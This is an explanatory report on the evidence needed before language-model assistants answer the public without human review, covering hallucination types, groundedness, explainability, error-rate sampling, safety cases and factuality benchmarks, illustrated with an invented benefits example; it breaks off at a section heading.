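# What must be shown before language models serve the public directly: reliability, hallucination and explainability

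## What direct deployment means and what can go wrong in an answer

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. Companies train these models on very large collections of writing and offer them to the public as chat assistants. The best known is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released at the end of 2022. People ask these assistants about symptoms, tenancies, tax returns and welfare benefits, and may act on the answers without showing them to anyone else.

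Direct deployment means offering a model's answers to members of the public without a qualified person reviewing each one first. A doctor, lawyer or adviser who checks or interprets the output before the user acts on it is an intermediary. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) describes hundreds of physicians who help write test scenarios and scoring criteria, and physicians who tried the health feature extensively before its release. None of them sees the answer that a particular user receives, so the service is still direct deployment. A clinic has an intermediary if it uses the same model to draft replies that a nurse then edits and sends.

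Direct deployment has already happened on a very large scale. ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026), a news report from December; OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gave the same figure in September. More than 300 million people a week ask it about health, by OpenAI's count in July. These are the company's own numbers, and they measure use, not quality. Patil, Karabacak and colleagues (2026), in *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, claim that patients consulting general-purpose assistants on their own now account for the largest share of all medical use of language models. They cite no measurement, but OpenAI's figures make the claim plausible.

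Many of these people have no professional available when they ask. The Decoder's *OpenAI reveals 600,000 weekly health queries from hospital deserts*, citing figures an OpenAI executive posted, reports that seven in ten health queries from American users arrive outside office hours, and that about 600,000 messages a week come from places at least half an hour's drive from a hospital. Since people already use language models this way, evidence is now needed mainly to decide which services should continue, for which questions, and under what limits, rather than whether to permit direct deployment at all.

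### How a model produces an answer

Models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the user's question, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The system picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Each step amounts to computing

P(next token | question, answer so far),

where the upright bar means "given". Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability of Large Language Models*, trace this idea back to statistical programs that considered only the few preceding words. Nearly all current models use a design called the Transformer, which calculates how much weight each token should place on the other tokens in the text. A savings figure near the start of a long question can thus affect a word much later in the answer. Further training on examples and ratings from people makes the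 output read like a helpful reply.

This procedure has no separate step that checks a finished sentence against the facts, which is one reason a false sentence can read as smoothly as a true one. The system also usually picks tokens with some element of chance, so the same question can produce different answers.

Many services add a search. In retrieval-augmented generation, the system first fetches relevant documents, for example pages from a benefits agency's website, and copies passages from them into the text from which the model works. The step becomes

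P(next token | question, passages, answer so far).

The model still calculates its answer in the same way as before, but with better material. The operator can now correct a fact by replacing a document instead of retraining the model, and the answer can include a link. But the passages only influence the answer, so the model may not follow them. Patil and colleagues list several ways this design can fail. The search may miss a relevant document or information scattered across several, or the answer may cite a passage that only weakly supports the claim. Some operators avoid the search by putting whole documents into a very long prompt. Patil and colleagues also note that models can still struggle with such prompts when the important information is sparse, contradictory or hard to locate.

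### What an intermediary adds

The Heating Grant, a benefit invented for this example, goes to people aged 66 or over who have savings below £12,000. Until last April the limit was £10,000. People who live in care homes cannot get it. Other eligible people must claim by 31 January to be paid. A woman writes: "I am 68 and have £11,000 in savings. Can I get the Heating Grant?"

An adviser at a desk would probably first ask her where she lives. The adviser would then check this year's leaflet instead of relying on memory, tell her that she qualifies and that the deadline is three weeks away, and perhaps notice a second benefit that she qualifies for but has not mentioned. If the advice was wrong, she would know whom to blame. The adviser therefore elicits facts, checks the rule, interprets it for her case and takes responsibility for the result. Patil and colleagues describe how physicians similarly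 gather missing information, test assumptions, communicate uncertainty, consider what the patient wants and decide when doing nothing is safer than intervening. A clinician who signs a note that software drafted remains responsible for it.

Without the adviser, the system or the user has to do this work, or nobody does it. The system can do some of it. OpenAI reports progress in getting its models to ask for missing context, and it lets American users connect their medical records so they don't have to retype their history. Much of the checking is left to the user, which is a lot to expect of someone who asked because she did not know the rule. OpenAI encourages users to verify important information and to discuss medical decisions with a healthcare provider.

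Direct deployment should still be compared with human professionals rather than a perfect adviser. Professionals also forget exceptions, and Patil and colleagues conclude from trials with physicians that a clinician and a model together can do worse than the model alone.

### Five faults in one answer

A good reply to the woman's question would be "Yes, unless you live in a care home, and you must claim by 31 January." Each reply below goes wrong in a different way.

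| Fault | Reply | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| False statement | "Yes. Payment is automatic, so you need not claim." | The agency pays only people who claim. |
| Unsupported statement | "Yes, unless you live in a care home. Claim by 31 January; most decisions take three weeks." | The agency's documents contain nothing about decision times. |
| Omission | "Yes. You are over 66 and your savings are below £12,000." | Both statements are true, but the deadline and the care-home rule are missing. |
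| Outdated fact | "No. Your savings must be below £10,000." | The limit rose last April. |
| Inconsistency on repetition | "Yes" in the morning, "No" in the afternoon. | Neither her circumstances nor the rules have changed. |

All five of these replies read equally well. Patil and colleagues warn that fluent text can create an illusion of certainty. A reader who sees only one reply will find little in its wording to suggest a problem.

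Part of this list is usually called hallucination, which means a plausible statement that a model presents as fact although it is false or its sources don't support it. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) similarly defines it as fluent content that is factually inaccurate or unsupported by external evidence. False statements, unsupported statements and outdated facts all qualify.

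Outdated facts still deserve a separate name because their cause and remedy are different. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, puts errors about time in their own category and lists old training data among the causes of hallucination. The £10,000 limit was once correct, and it may appear on thousands of older web pages but be absent from a few recent ones. Somebody has to keep both the documents and the test questions current, because graders using last year's answer key would mark the wrong reply as right.

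An omission is a missing exception, condition or warning that makes an otherwise true answer unsafe to act on. It is harder to catch than a falsehood because someone checking the reply sentence by sentence will find nothing false. Researchers disagree on whether to count omissions as hallucinations. Cossio counts some, such as when a model drops crucial details from a document it is summarising, whereas Patil and colleagues ask studies to report harmful omissions and hallucinated facts as separate outcomes. Separate reporting is more useful for judging a public service, because a service could bring its hallucination rate close to zero by giving very short answers, and the woman would still miss her deadline.

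Inconsistency does not show up in any single reply, so an evaluator who asks each question only once will miss it, as will the user. It arises partly because the model picks tokens with some randomness. A slightly different wording can also change which passages the search returns, and Patil and colleagues point out that a system's behaviour can shift when the vendor updates the model or the operator edits its instructions or documents. Public bodies have a further reason to object to inconsistency, because two neighbours in identical circumstances may receive opposite advice.

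The type of fault is a poor guide to its seriousness. A serious error is a wrong or incomplete answer that could cause substantial harm if the user acted on it. The remark about three weeks is probably harmless to someone who can wait for the money, but it could be serious for someone who relies on it to order heating oil on credit. An eligible person who receives the outdated "No" loses the whole grant and is unlikely ever to find out.

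### Accuracy and groundedness

An answer is accurate to the extent that it matches the facts, and grounded to the extent that the documents given to the system support its statements. Accuracy and groundedness often occur together, and vendors sometimes conflate them, but an answer can have either without the other.

Alansari and Luqman give an example of a statement that may be accurate without being grounded. A user asks who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*, and the model names the right author but adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797, a detail absent from the reference text. The opposite case, a grounded statement that is inaccurate, is more dangerous for a benefits service. If last year's leaflet is still in the document store and the search finds it, the reply "Your savings must be below £10,000" matches its source and has a working link, but is wrong because the leaflet is out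 of date.

A high groundedness score therefore indicates accuracy only if the source documents are accurate, and someone must confirm that they are. The measure remains popular because a checker can compare an answer with a passage immediately, without knowing the right answer, whereas a test of accuracy needs an independent and current reference. Groundedness also does not reveal the missing deadline, because every sentence in an incomplete reply may have a source.

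Research in this area uses its terms inconsistently. Writers on hallucination often use "faithfulness" to mean groundedness, and Alansari and Luqman extend it to cover ignored instructions and logical errors, such as answering 50 to 5 + 5 × 5. Writers on explanation use the same word in a different sense, explained below. Definitions of "extrinsic hallucination" also vary. Alansari and Luqman use it for added content that cannot be verified against the source, even if true, while Cossio uses it for content inconsistent with the training data or with reality, so two published rates of extrinsic hallucination may not measure the same thing.

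### Three meanings of explainability

A supplier who promises "explainable" answers may have any of three things in mind.

The first is showing sources. The reply about the Heating Grant links to the agency's page, ideally to the sentence that gives the savings limit. The woman can then check whether the reply is grounded and, if the page is dated, whether it is current. The link does not help her find a rule that the reply leaves out unless she reads the rest of the page.

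An answer can also give reasons, such as "You qualify because you are over 66 and your savings are below £12,000." Such reasons are useful even without a link because they show the assumptions behind the answer. If half of the £11,000 belongs to her sister, she can see that the figure needs correcting. However, a model generates reasons in the same way as any other text, and they may not describe how it reached the answer. A faithful explanation reports what actually produced the answer, not just a plausible reason for it. Atakishiyev and colleagues caution that it remains unclear whether the step-by-step reasoning that models display is faithful.

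The third meaning is a description of the model's internal workings. Researchers in this field, called mechanistic interpretability, try to identify which internal computations correspond to which concepts and how these combine to produce an output. One tool, the sparse autoencoder, breaks down the activity of a model's artificial neurons into features that a person can recognise. Patil and colleagues find the early results encouraging but limited. Researchers have validated most of the methods only on smaller models and narrow tasks, findings from one version of a model may not carry over to the next, and nobody has yet reliably extracted the causal mechanism behind an output as complex as a specific diagnosis. A supplier who claims to offer this kind of explanation for a consumer service today is overstating what the research has shown.

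The terminology for explanations is also loose. Atakishiyev and colleagues separate "local" explanations, which concern a single output, from mechanistic accounts of the model, and the work they review classes both sources and stated reasons as local. That grouping suits researchers but is less helpful to buyers, because an answer can have excellent links and invented reasons, or the other way round.

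Atakishiyev and colleagues distinguish regulatory, scientific, industrial, developmental and social purposes for explanations, and conclude that the value of an explanation varies with its audience. The woman with £11,000 needs a few sentences in ordinary language that explain which rule applies and as of what date, which of her circumstances the answer relies on, what would change the answer, and what she should do next. An account of neuron activity or a list of 20 links would not help her.

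To find which part of the system caused a wrong "No", a developer needs the exact question, the passages the search returned, the instructions to the model, and the model's version and settings. If the search returned last year's leaflet, the document store needs repair. If it returned the current leaflet and the reply contradicted it, the fault is in the generation step, and a better search will not help.

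Regulators have to judge the service as well as the single reply, so they need to know how often such errors occur, among which groups of users, who was responsible for the documents and what the operator did after the first complaint. For tools connected to health records, Patil and colleagues recommend logging inputs, outputs, the model's version and, where appropriate, the final human action. In direct deployment the log will usually lack that final action, because the user is the next person to act on the answer and the operator may never learn what she did.

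## Stating what has to be proved

Nobody can test whether an assistant that answers questions about the Heating Grant is "reliable enough", because no result would contradict the phrase. A bare percentage, such as the 90% accuracy that Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports for the British government's chatbot, is more informative, but it leaves open whether the other tenth of the answers cost anyone anything. A testable claim settles such matters before testing starts, so that the operator cannot pick the favourable reading afterwards. For the Heating Grant it might run:

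> In version 3.2 of the assistant, fewer than 1 in 10,000 answers to the public's questions about eligibility, amounts and deadlines contain a serious error. For each listed group of users and each listed type of question, the figure is below 1 in 1,000. The assistant causes fewer harmful outcomes than the helpline and website did in the year before launch.

The version has to cover the model, its instructions, the search settings and the documents. Lee, Zhu and colleagues point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) that many operators rent their model from a supplier who may update it outside their control. After such an update, the old test results apply to a version that is no longer in use.

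Lee and colleagues distinguish absolute claims (the system is acceptably safe), marginal claims (it is at least as safe as something else) and constrained claims (it is safe within stated limits). The claim above combines all three. One of their constrained examples is a system that is safe when authorised employees use it on internal text. A public service can limit its topics in this way but can't choose its users, so the claim has to cover anyone who uses it, including the son who asks on his mother's behalf and misstates her savings.

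Restricting a language model to certain topics does not guarantee correct answers on those topics. *In Large Language Models We Trust?*, an opinion article in Communications of the ACM, notes that engineers normally learn a machine's "safe operating range", such as the clock speeds at which a chip works without error, but that researchers have found no such range for language models. According to the article, extensive testing should still yield an error rate. Narrowing the topics is worthwhile because it reduces what the operator has to test.

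### Classes of error

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) explains that safety engineers define risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity. A single tolerable rate for all errors would ignore severity, so each class of error needs its own rate. The rates below are invented.

| Class | Example | Tolerable rate |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | An unsupported remark about decision times, made to someone who can wait | 1 in 20 answers |
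| Recoverable | The wrong form, which the agency sends back in time | 1 in 100 |
| Serious | "No" to an eligible person, or a missing deadline | 1 in 10,000 |
| Serious, with danger to life | Grant rules, but no emergency contact, for someone who writes that she is ill from the cold | Too low to establish by sampling |

People who know what the losses mean, such as benefits advisers and claimants, should define these classes before anyone sees a test result. Cases near the boundaries are hard to classify. Bearing & Course Advisory's *The model is not the service* (2026), a consultancy's opinion piece, recounts an exchange reported by The Times. A user asked GOV.UK Chat what would happen to tax-free childcare if an income of £99,000 rose by £1,000. The chatbot replied that the user would stay eligible because no upper limit applied at that level. In fact, people whose expected adjusted net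 income is over £100,000 are excluded. The conclusion may have been right at exactly £100,000, but a parent who believed the reason could lose the benefit with the next small pay rise. A grader who looked only at the conclusion might record no error.

### From error rates to harmed people

The tolerable rates should come from the number of people an operator is prepared to see harmed. Let the assistant give 1,000,000 answers a month, of which 10% are inaccurate. Of the inaccurate answers 2% are serious errors, and users act on 30% of those. The expected number of harmful outcomes is

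1,000,000 × 0.10 × 0.02 × 0.30 = 600 a month.

All these figures are invented, and the last two are the hardest to obtain. "Acting on" an answer has to include giving up, because an eligible woman who reads "No" and does nothing loses the grant. Doing nothing takes no effort, so the share of people who act on a wrong answer may well be higher for a "No" than for a "Yes". If that share were 60%, the total would be 1,200.

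This number can stay the same even when accuracy improves. If the developers halve the rate of inaccurate answers to 5% by fixing only minor errors, the share of the remaining errors that are serious doubles to 4%, and the number is still 600.

The calculation also works backwards, from the harm an operator will accept to the error rate it can allow. If the operator accepts 30 harmful outcomes a month, and users act on 30% of serious errors, it can allow 100 serious errors a month, or 1 in 10,000 answers. The service in the example makes 2,000 a month, or 1 in 500, which is twenty times that limit.

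### What to compare the service with

Whether 600 harmful outcomes would be an improvement depends on what would have happened without the system. The comparator is whatever users would rely on instead, and there are several possibilities.

Perfection is the strictest standard. A public body that writes the rules has little excuse for misstating them, and one fault in a chatbot can mislead thousands of people, whereas an adviser's mistake misleads one caller. But no amount of testing can establish perfection. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that showing a failure rate below one in a billion by sampling alone would take about three billion runs without a failure. Requiring perfection would also leave people without the service while the operator pursued it. Feakins and colleagues describe a more workable standard from British safety regulation, which requires risk to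 be reduced until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that the cost of any further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. An operator who could cheaply prevent a known serious error would then have to do so, even if the service was already better than every alternative.

Web search is closer to what many people do now. The UK government's *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support* presents GOV.UK Chat as a replacement for long waits on hold and for searching more than 80,000 pages of guidance. A fair comparison must measure what users conclude, since a search page may contain the right rule without the reader finding it. Bearing & Course Advisory argues that a chatbot does more of the interpretation than search does, so its operator takes on a different responsibility. Search is also changing as a basis for comparison, because results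 now often begin with an AI summary, and many people would ask a general-purpose assistant instead.

#### The helpline, as measured

Helplines are the natural comparison for a government service, and their error rates can be surprisingly high. For *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025), the Office of the Auditor General of Canada placed 167 calls to the tax agency with general questions and reviewed a representative sample of the agency's recorded calls.

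| Enquiry | Test calls: accurate | Test calls: complete | Recorded general questions: accurate | Recorded account questions: accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual taxes | 17% | 17% | 50% | 93% |
| Benefits | 56% | 33% | 89% | 98% |
| Business taxes | 54% | 31% | 80% | 71% |

The Canada Revenue Agency disputes the impression this gives. Its *Contact centre accuracy and service representatives training* (2025) reports 92% accuracy, based on the agency's own review of more than 100,000 recordings a year. It adds that the 17% figure is based on 50 calls and that general questions make up only about a fifth of the agency's calls. With 50 calls, the margin of error is roughly ten percentage points either way, so accuracy on those questions would still be below 30%. The agency's reviewers may also be lenient. They had rated 87% of a sample of individual-tax calls accurate and complete, but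 when the auditors rechecked the sample, they found 84% accurate and only 74% complete.

The same helpline's measured accuracy is 17% or 92%, depending on who measures it and which questions they ask, so a supplier could choose the lower figure as the one to beat and an opponent the higher. A fair comparison would put the same questions to the helpline and the assistant in the same weeks, and have the same people grade both without knowing which is which. In a very small comparison of this kind among chatbots, the Canadian auditors found that the agency's chatbot, Charlie, answered two of six questions accurately, while publicly available AI tools answered five. Six questions are far too few for a ranking, because five correct answers are compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 36% to over 99%.

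#### A professional, or nobody

A system should be compared with a professional where the stakes are high and the user would otherwise have consulted one. Direct deployment removes that intermediary, so the operator should show that this does no damage. The operator could claim, in wording that Lee and colleagues suggest, that the system's error rate is no higher than the human baseline at 95% confidence. However, few people would pay a lawyer to ask about a heating grant, so a professional baseline does not suit every question. Comparing isolated answers also leaves out the rest of a professional's work. Ian Murray, then the minister responsible, told The Times that GOV.UK Chat was "much more accurate than the human context". Bearing & Course Advisory objects that the measure covered only the chatbot's answers, and that the proper comparison is between whole services, including follow-up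 questions, referrals and responsibility for what happens next.

For many people the alternative is no help at all. In 2024–25 the Canadian agency received 32.2 million calls, and its agents answered 10.4 million after an average wait of 31 minutes. Callers abandoned 7.6 million, and the agency sent 8.6 million to automated services without offering an agent. Some of these callers found what they needed or called again, so the gap between calls received and calls answered does not measure how many people went without advice. Still, any measure of a helpline's accuracy covers only the callers who get through.

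Whether the assistant is safer can depend on what happens to people who would otherwise get no answer. Suppose that without it, 400,000 of the million monthly questions would reach an adviser, and the advisers' mistakes would cause 320 harmful outcomes. The other 600,000 questions would go unanswered. If 1 in 1,000 of those led to a substantial loss, such as an unclaimed grant, that would add 600 harmful outcomes and bring the total to 920. The assistant would then be safer, since it leads to 600 in all. If the figure were 1 in 5,000, the total would be only 440 and the assistant would make matters worse. The break-even point is about 1 in 2,100. An operator therefore has to estimate what happens to people who never get an answer, for instance by following up callers who hang up.

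Comparing the assistant only with "no help" is too lenient, because almost any service is better than nothing for somebody. It would also reward a public body for running down its helpline. According to Civil Service World's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*, the British technology department believes the chatbot could deal with up to half of the queries at some call centres. If managers cut staff on that basis, the chatbot would look better in later comparisons because the helpline had got worse. The sample claim avoids this by using the year before launch as the comparator. The most defensible choice is the mix of alternatives that users actually had at that date, together with an absolute limit on serious errors, so that a poor assistant can't pass just because the helpline was also poor.

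### How many answers to test

A test that finds no serious error does not show that the rate is zero. If each answer independently has a probability p of containing one, the chance of finding none in n answers is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. This "rule of three" is well known in medicine. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to surgeons who might take a run of uncomplicated operations as proof of safety. Claiming fewer than 1 error in 100 answers requires 299 clean answers, as Kaur (2026) also reports in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. Claiming fewer than 1 in 10,000 requires about 30,000.

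A single serious error among the 30,000 means the claim has not been proved. The operator can plan from the start to allow one error, but this requires a larger sample. For the 1 in 100 claim, *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) gives a sample size of 473 when one failure is allowed. The same calculation for 1 in 10,000 gives about 47,400. The operator must choose the size beforehand, because extending the sample whenever an error appears gives a bad service repeated chances to pass.

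A good service can also fail this test. A service with a true error rate of 1 in 10,000 has only a 5% chance of giving 30,000 answers without an error, and one with a tenth of that rate would still fail about a quarter of the time. In practice, a service has to be much safer than the limit to be likely to pass.

The rule also depends on conditions that are easy to break:

- The answers must be independent. Three hundred questions asked a hundred times each are not 30,000 independent tests of what the public asks. Repetition is still necessary for a short list of critical questions. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found failures in about 5.5% of repeated safety tests even at the setting that minimises random choice, and small numbers of repeats underestimated the rate.
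- The questions must resemble those of real users, and developers must not have tuned the system on them. Kaur treats these as separate requirements that a larger sample cannot satisfy.
- The graders must notice the errors. If they catch only 80% of serious errors, the bound rises to 3/(0.8n), and the operator needs 37,500 clean answers.

Grading 30,000 answers by hand at five minutes each takes 2,500 hours. An LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's answers, is much cheaper but makes mistakes. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) describes how to correct for these mistakes by estimating the judge's error rates from a small calibration set and setting a stricter pass mark to allow for uncertainty in that estimate.

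Putting the upper bound of 1 in 10,000 into the harm calculation gives 30 harmful outcomes a month, but this is not a forecast, because a clean test is also compatible with far fewer. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that such deliberately cautious figures can backfire in later decisions. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that the pessimism compounds when analysts multiply several bounds together, and that comparisons that mix methods become incoherent. Comparing the assistant's upper bound with the helpline's average would be a mistake of this kind. Operators should compare the best estimate for each and report the uncertainty of both.

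Sampling cannot show that the most dangerous class meets its limit, because a limit of 1 in a million would take three million answers without an error. Kaur concludes that below a calculable rate, evaluators should require other evidence instead of bigger tests. One approach in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* is to prove most of a program correct by reasoning and sample only the remainder. Nobody can prove a language model's answers correct in this way, but ordinary program code could add the claim deadline and an emergency number to every reply, and engineers can check that code directly.

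### Rare questions and vulnerable groups

The assistant can meet the overall limit while serving one group badly. If 1% of its questions concern care-home residents, and 1 in 200 of those answers contains a serious error while no other answers do, the overall rate is 1 in 20,000. That meets the limit, but the service still makes 50 serious errors a month, all affecting the same group. A random sample of 30,000 answers would include only about 300 on care homes, and there is a 22% chance that none of those would contain a serious error.

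The Canadian recordings show the same effect in a real service. For individual taxes, agents were right on 93% of account questions but only 50% of general ones. If general questions made up a fifth of those calls, as they do across the agency, the average would still be 84%.

The solution is to sample each important group separately. Finding no serious errors in 3,000 answers about care homes would support the 1 in 1,000 limit for that group. In the example above, a sample of that size would contain about 15 serious errors. To get the overall rate, the analyst multiplies each group's rate by its share of real questions and adds the results. Without this weighting, the extra care-home answers would distort the overall rate.

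Groups can be types of question, such as those about a newly changed rule, or types of user, such as people with limited literacy or those writing in a second language. Official languages also need their own samples. The Open Data Institute (ODI) plans to extend CitizenQuery-UK, its set of test questions about government services, to Welsh. Testing 500 rare topics at 3,000 answers each would take 1.5 million answers, so operators will have to pool topics that are likely to fail for the same reason and refer questions on some of the others to a person. They should also expect some groups to pass by chance. If twenty groups were all exactly at the limit, about one would pass, which matters if the operator opens the service to whichever groups pass.

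### Putting the argument together

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues, and other industries where failures can kill have since adopted it. Lee and colleagues divide it into claims, evidence, and the arguments that explain why the evidence supports the claims. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) also records "defeaters", which are facts that would undo a claim. A short case for the Heating Grant assistant could look like this:

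| Claim | Evidence, and why it supports the claim | Defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The documents are current and complete. | Benefits staff check every page after each rule change. The assistant answers from these pages, so their errors become its errors. | A rule changes and nobody tells the staff. |
| Serious errors occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 answers. | Graders find none in 30,000 answers to a random sample of real questions, which predicts the rate in use. | Graders miss errors, or the public starts asking different questions. |
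| No listed group exceeds 1 in 1,000. | Graders find none in 3,000 answers for each group. | The list omits a group. |
| People in danger reach emergency help. | Engineers inspect and test the code that adds the emergency number to every reply. | The number is out of service. |
| The assistant causes less harm than the earlier service. | The same graders score both on the same questions, and researchers follow up people who never got an answer. | Users trust the assistant more and check less. |
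| The tested version is the one in use. | The operator fixes the version and repeats the tests after every change. | The supplier updates the model without notice. |

The reasons in the middle column are easy to leave out. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published example for AI that places evidence directly under a claim, with no argument connecting them. A reader can see that someone ran a test, but not why the result should apply when the public uses the system.

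The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) lists six criteria that could supply much of the evidence for a similar service: groundedness, relevance and answer rate, factual accuracy, factual completeness, reliability, and reputational safety. However, none measures how badly a wrong answer would hurt the user, and reputational safety partly concerns the operator's interests. A safety case built on these criteria would still need severity classes and a comparator.

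The method's main weakness is what safety engineers call "paper safety", where the document merely confirms a decision already made. Feakins and colleagues recommend starting the case during development, so that it can influence the design, and maintaining it until the system is retired. They also describe a risk owner, who decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. For the Heating Grant, the risk owner should be a named official with the power to switch the assistant off, and the case should specify which defeaters require the official to do so.

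## Scoring answers for accuracy and completeness

Every error rate in a safety case depends on a person or program marking answers as right or wrong. This is easy for a date of birth but harder for a reply about the Heating Grant, which contains several statements, may leave out others, and can be right for one reader and wrong for another. Researchers have developed four main ways of marking answers. Each detects different faults, so the same reply can get full marks under one and fail under another.

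### Short questions with one known answer

SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in late 2024, has 4,326 questions, each with a single short answer. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cut the set to 1,000, partly because it contained many near-duplicates (119 questions were about when Colombian municipalities were founded) and wrong or ambiguous reference answers. One remaining question is about the longitude of Lilongwe. An LLM judge marks each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

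The headline score combines a, the share of all questions that the model answers correctly, with b, the share it gets right among those it attempts:

F1 = 2ab / (a + b).

Claude Opus 4 attempted only about a third of the questions. It answered 19% of all questions correctly and 54% of those it attempted, which gives an F1 of 28. GPT-4.1 attempted nearly all the questions and was right on about 40%, whether measured against all questions or only those it attempted. Which model is better depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer, which is discussed in the section on declining.

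The wording of the instructions also affects the score. Epoch AI, a research group that runs the test independently, reports on its *SimpleQA Verified* page that Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the questions when it received no further instructions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. In August 2026 the group began telling models that wrong guesses carry no penalty, and discarded its earlier scores. The new scores better measure what a model knows, but they are less useful for predicting how it behaves in a service that tells it to be careful.

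The judge ignores anything beyond the direct answer unless it contradicts the reference. If the question were "What is the savings limit for the Heating Grant?", the reply "£12,000, and payment is automatic" would pass, even if the second half is wrong and someone misses out on the grant because of it. The test also measures only memory. Haas and colleagues report nearly perfect results once models can use tools such as web search, so a low score is weak evidence about a service that looks up its answers.

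### Splitting a long answer into claims

To score longer answers, most researchers use some version of FActScore, a method from 2023. One language model splits the answer into single claims, a second checks each claim against a reference text such as a Wikipedia article, and the score is the share of claims that the text supports. A successor called SAFE checks the claims with web searches instead.

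One of the faulty replies to the woman with £11,000 in savings was "Yes, unless you live in a care home. Claim by 31 January; most decisions take three weeks". The agency's documents support three of its four claims, so it scores 75%. Another faulty reply, "Yes. You are over 66 and your savings are below £12,000", scores 100%, even though the woman will miss her deadline if she relies on it.

The result also depends heavily on the program that checks the claims. *FactBench* (2024) applied four such programs to GPT-4o's answers to the same prompts. FActScore put their factual accuracy at 57%, SAFE at 67%, VERIFY at 76% and Factcheck-GPT at 87%. A supplier's claim of "87% factual" therefore means very little unless the supplier names the checker, and comparisons between suppliers are meaningful only if they use the same one.

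### Support in supplied documents

FACTS Grounding (Google DeepMind, 2024) is closer to how a retrieval-augmented service works. The model receives a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a user's request, and an instruction to rely only on the document. Two LLM judges then decide whether the document supports the whole answer. A single unsupported claim fails the answer, so the remark about three weeks would reduce the first reply's score from 75% to zero.

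A model could get around this rule by giving vague answers. The judges therefore also fail replies that don't properly address the request, such as "The company faced challenges in Q3" when the user wanted the reasons for a fall in revenue. This check would probably still pass a specific and helpful reply that leaves out one condition. Like any measure of groundedness, the test also doesn't check whether the document itself is correct.

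*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) combines an updated version of this test with three others. FACTS Parametric covers facts the model recalls from memory, FACTS Search covers questions it answers with a search tool, and FACTS Multimodal covers questions about images. On 25 March 2026, the newsletter *AI Benchmark Digest* (Aggregate Digest, 2026) reported newer results for the memory and search tests.

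| Test | What the model may use | Leading model | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA Verified | Memory, no web search | Gemini 2.5 Pro | September 2025 | 55.6 (F1) |
| FACTS Parametric | Memory, no web search | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | March 2026 | 78.9% |
| FACTS Search | Web search | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | March 2026 | 85.6% |
| FACTS Grounding, version 2 | The supplied document only | Gemini 2.5 Pro | December 2025 | 74.2% |
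| FACTS Multimodal | The image and memory | Gemini 2.5 Pro | December 2025 | 46.9% |

The near-perfect results on SimpleQA Verified with tools are better evidence of the benefit of web search than the gap between 78.9% and 85.6%, because the questions stayed the same. The gap does not measure that benefit, since it compares two tests with different questions.

Google's models lead every row of the table, and Google also wrote the FACTS tests. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* advises caution about the rankings for this reason, but credits the researchers with detailed documentation and a private set of questions. Kaggle holds that private set and runs the tests, according to Google DeepMind (2025), but Google owns Kaggle. A buyer should give these rankings less weight than a test by an organisation that sells no models.

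### Rubrics that penalise omissions

None of these methods reliably catches the missing deadline. To do so, someone who knows the subject has to write down beforehand what a good answer must contain. The best-known example is HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025. For its 5,000 health conversations, 262 physicians wrote criteria worth up to 10 points, with negative points for harmful content. An LLM judge decides which criteria a reply meets, and the score is the total divided by the maximum possible. For the Heating Grant, benefits advisers might write:

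| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Confirms that she meets the age and savings rules | +5 |
| Says that care-home residents cannot get the grant | +7 |
| Says that she must claim by 31 January | +8 |
| Says that payment is automatic | −8 |

The reply that scored 100% on FActScore now gets 5 points out of 20, or 25%. But points earned on some criteria can offset a serious error on another. A reply that meets the first two criteria but omits the deadline scores 60%, and so does a reply that meets all three but adds that payment is automatic. Either reply could lead the woman to lose her grant. An average score can therefore look acceptable even when many answers contain a serious error, so an operator should report failures on the critical criteria separately.

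FACTS Multimodal applies a stricter rule. People list the essential facts for each question, and an answer counts as accurate only if it covers them and contradicts nothing. Models can rank differently on these two requirements. Gemini 3 Pro covered the essential facts in 68% of its answers and avoided contradictions in 57%, while GPT-5 covered the facts in 60% and avoided contradictions in 65%. Gemini 3 Pro met both requirements in 46% of its answers and GPT-5 in 44%. However, when Cheng and colleagues validated the judge, they counted half of the essential facts as enough coverage. A benefits service would need to require all of them, because a reply that covers two out of three could omit the deadline.

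Rubrics take experts a long time to write, and they detect only the omissions their writers thought of. If an adviser forgets the care-home rule when writing the criteria, the rubric will pass replies that also omit it. Two advisers should therefore write criteria independently and compare them.

### CitizenQuery-UK

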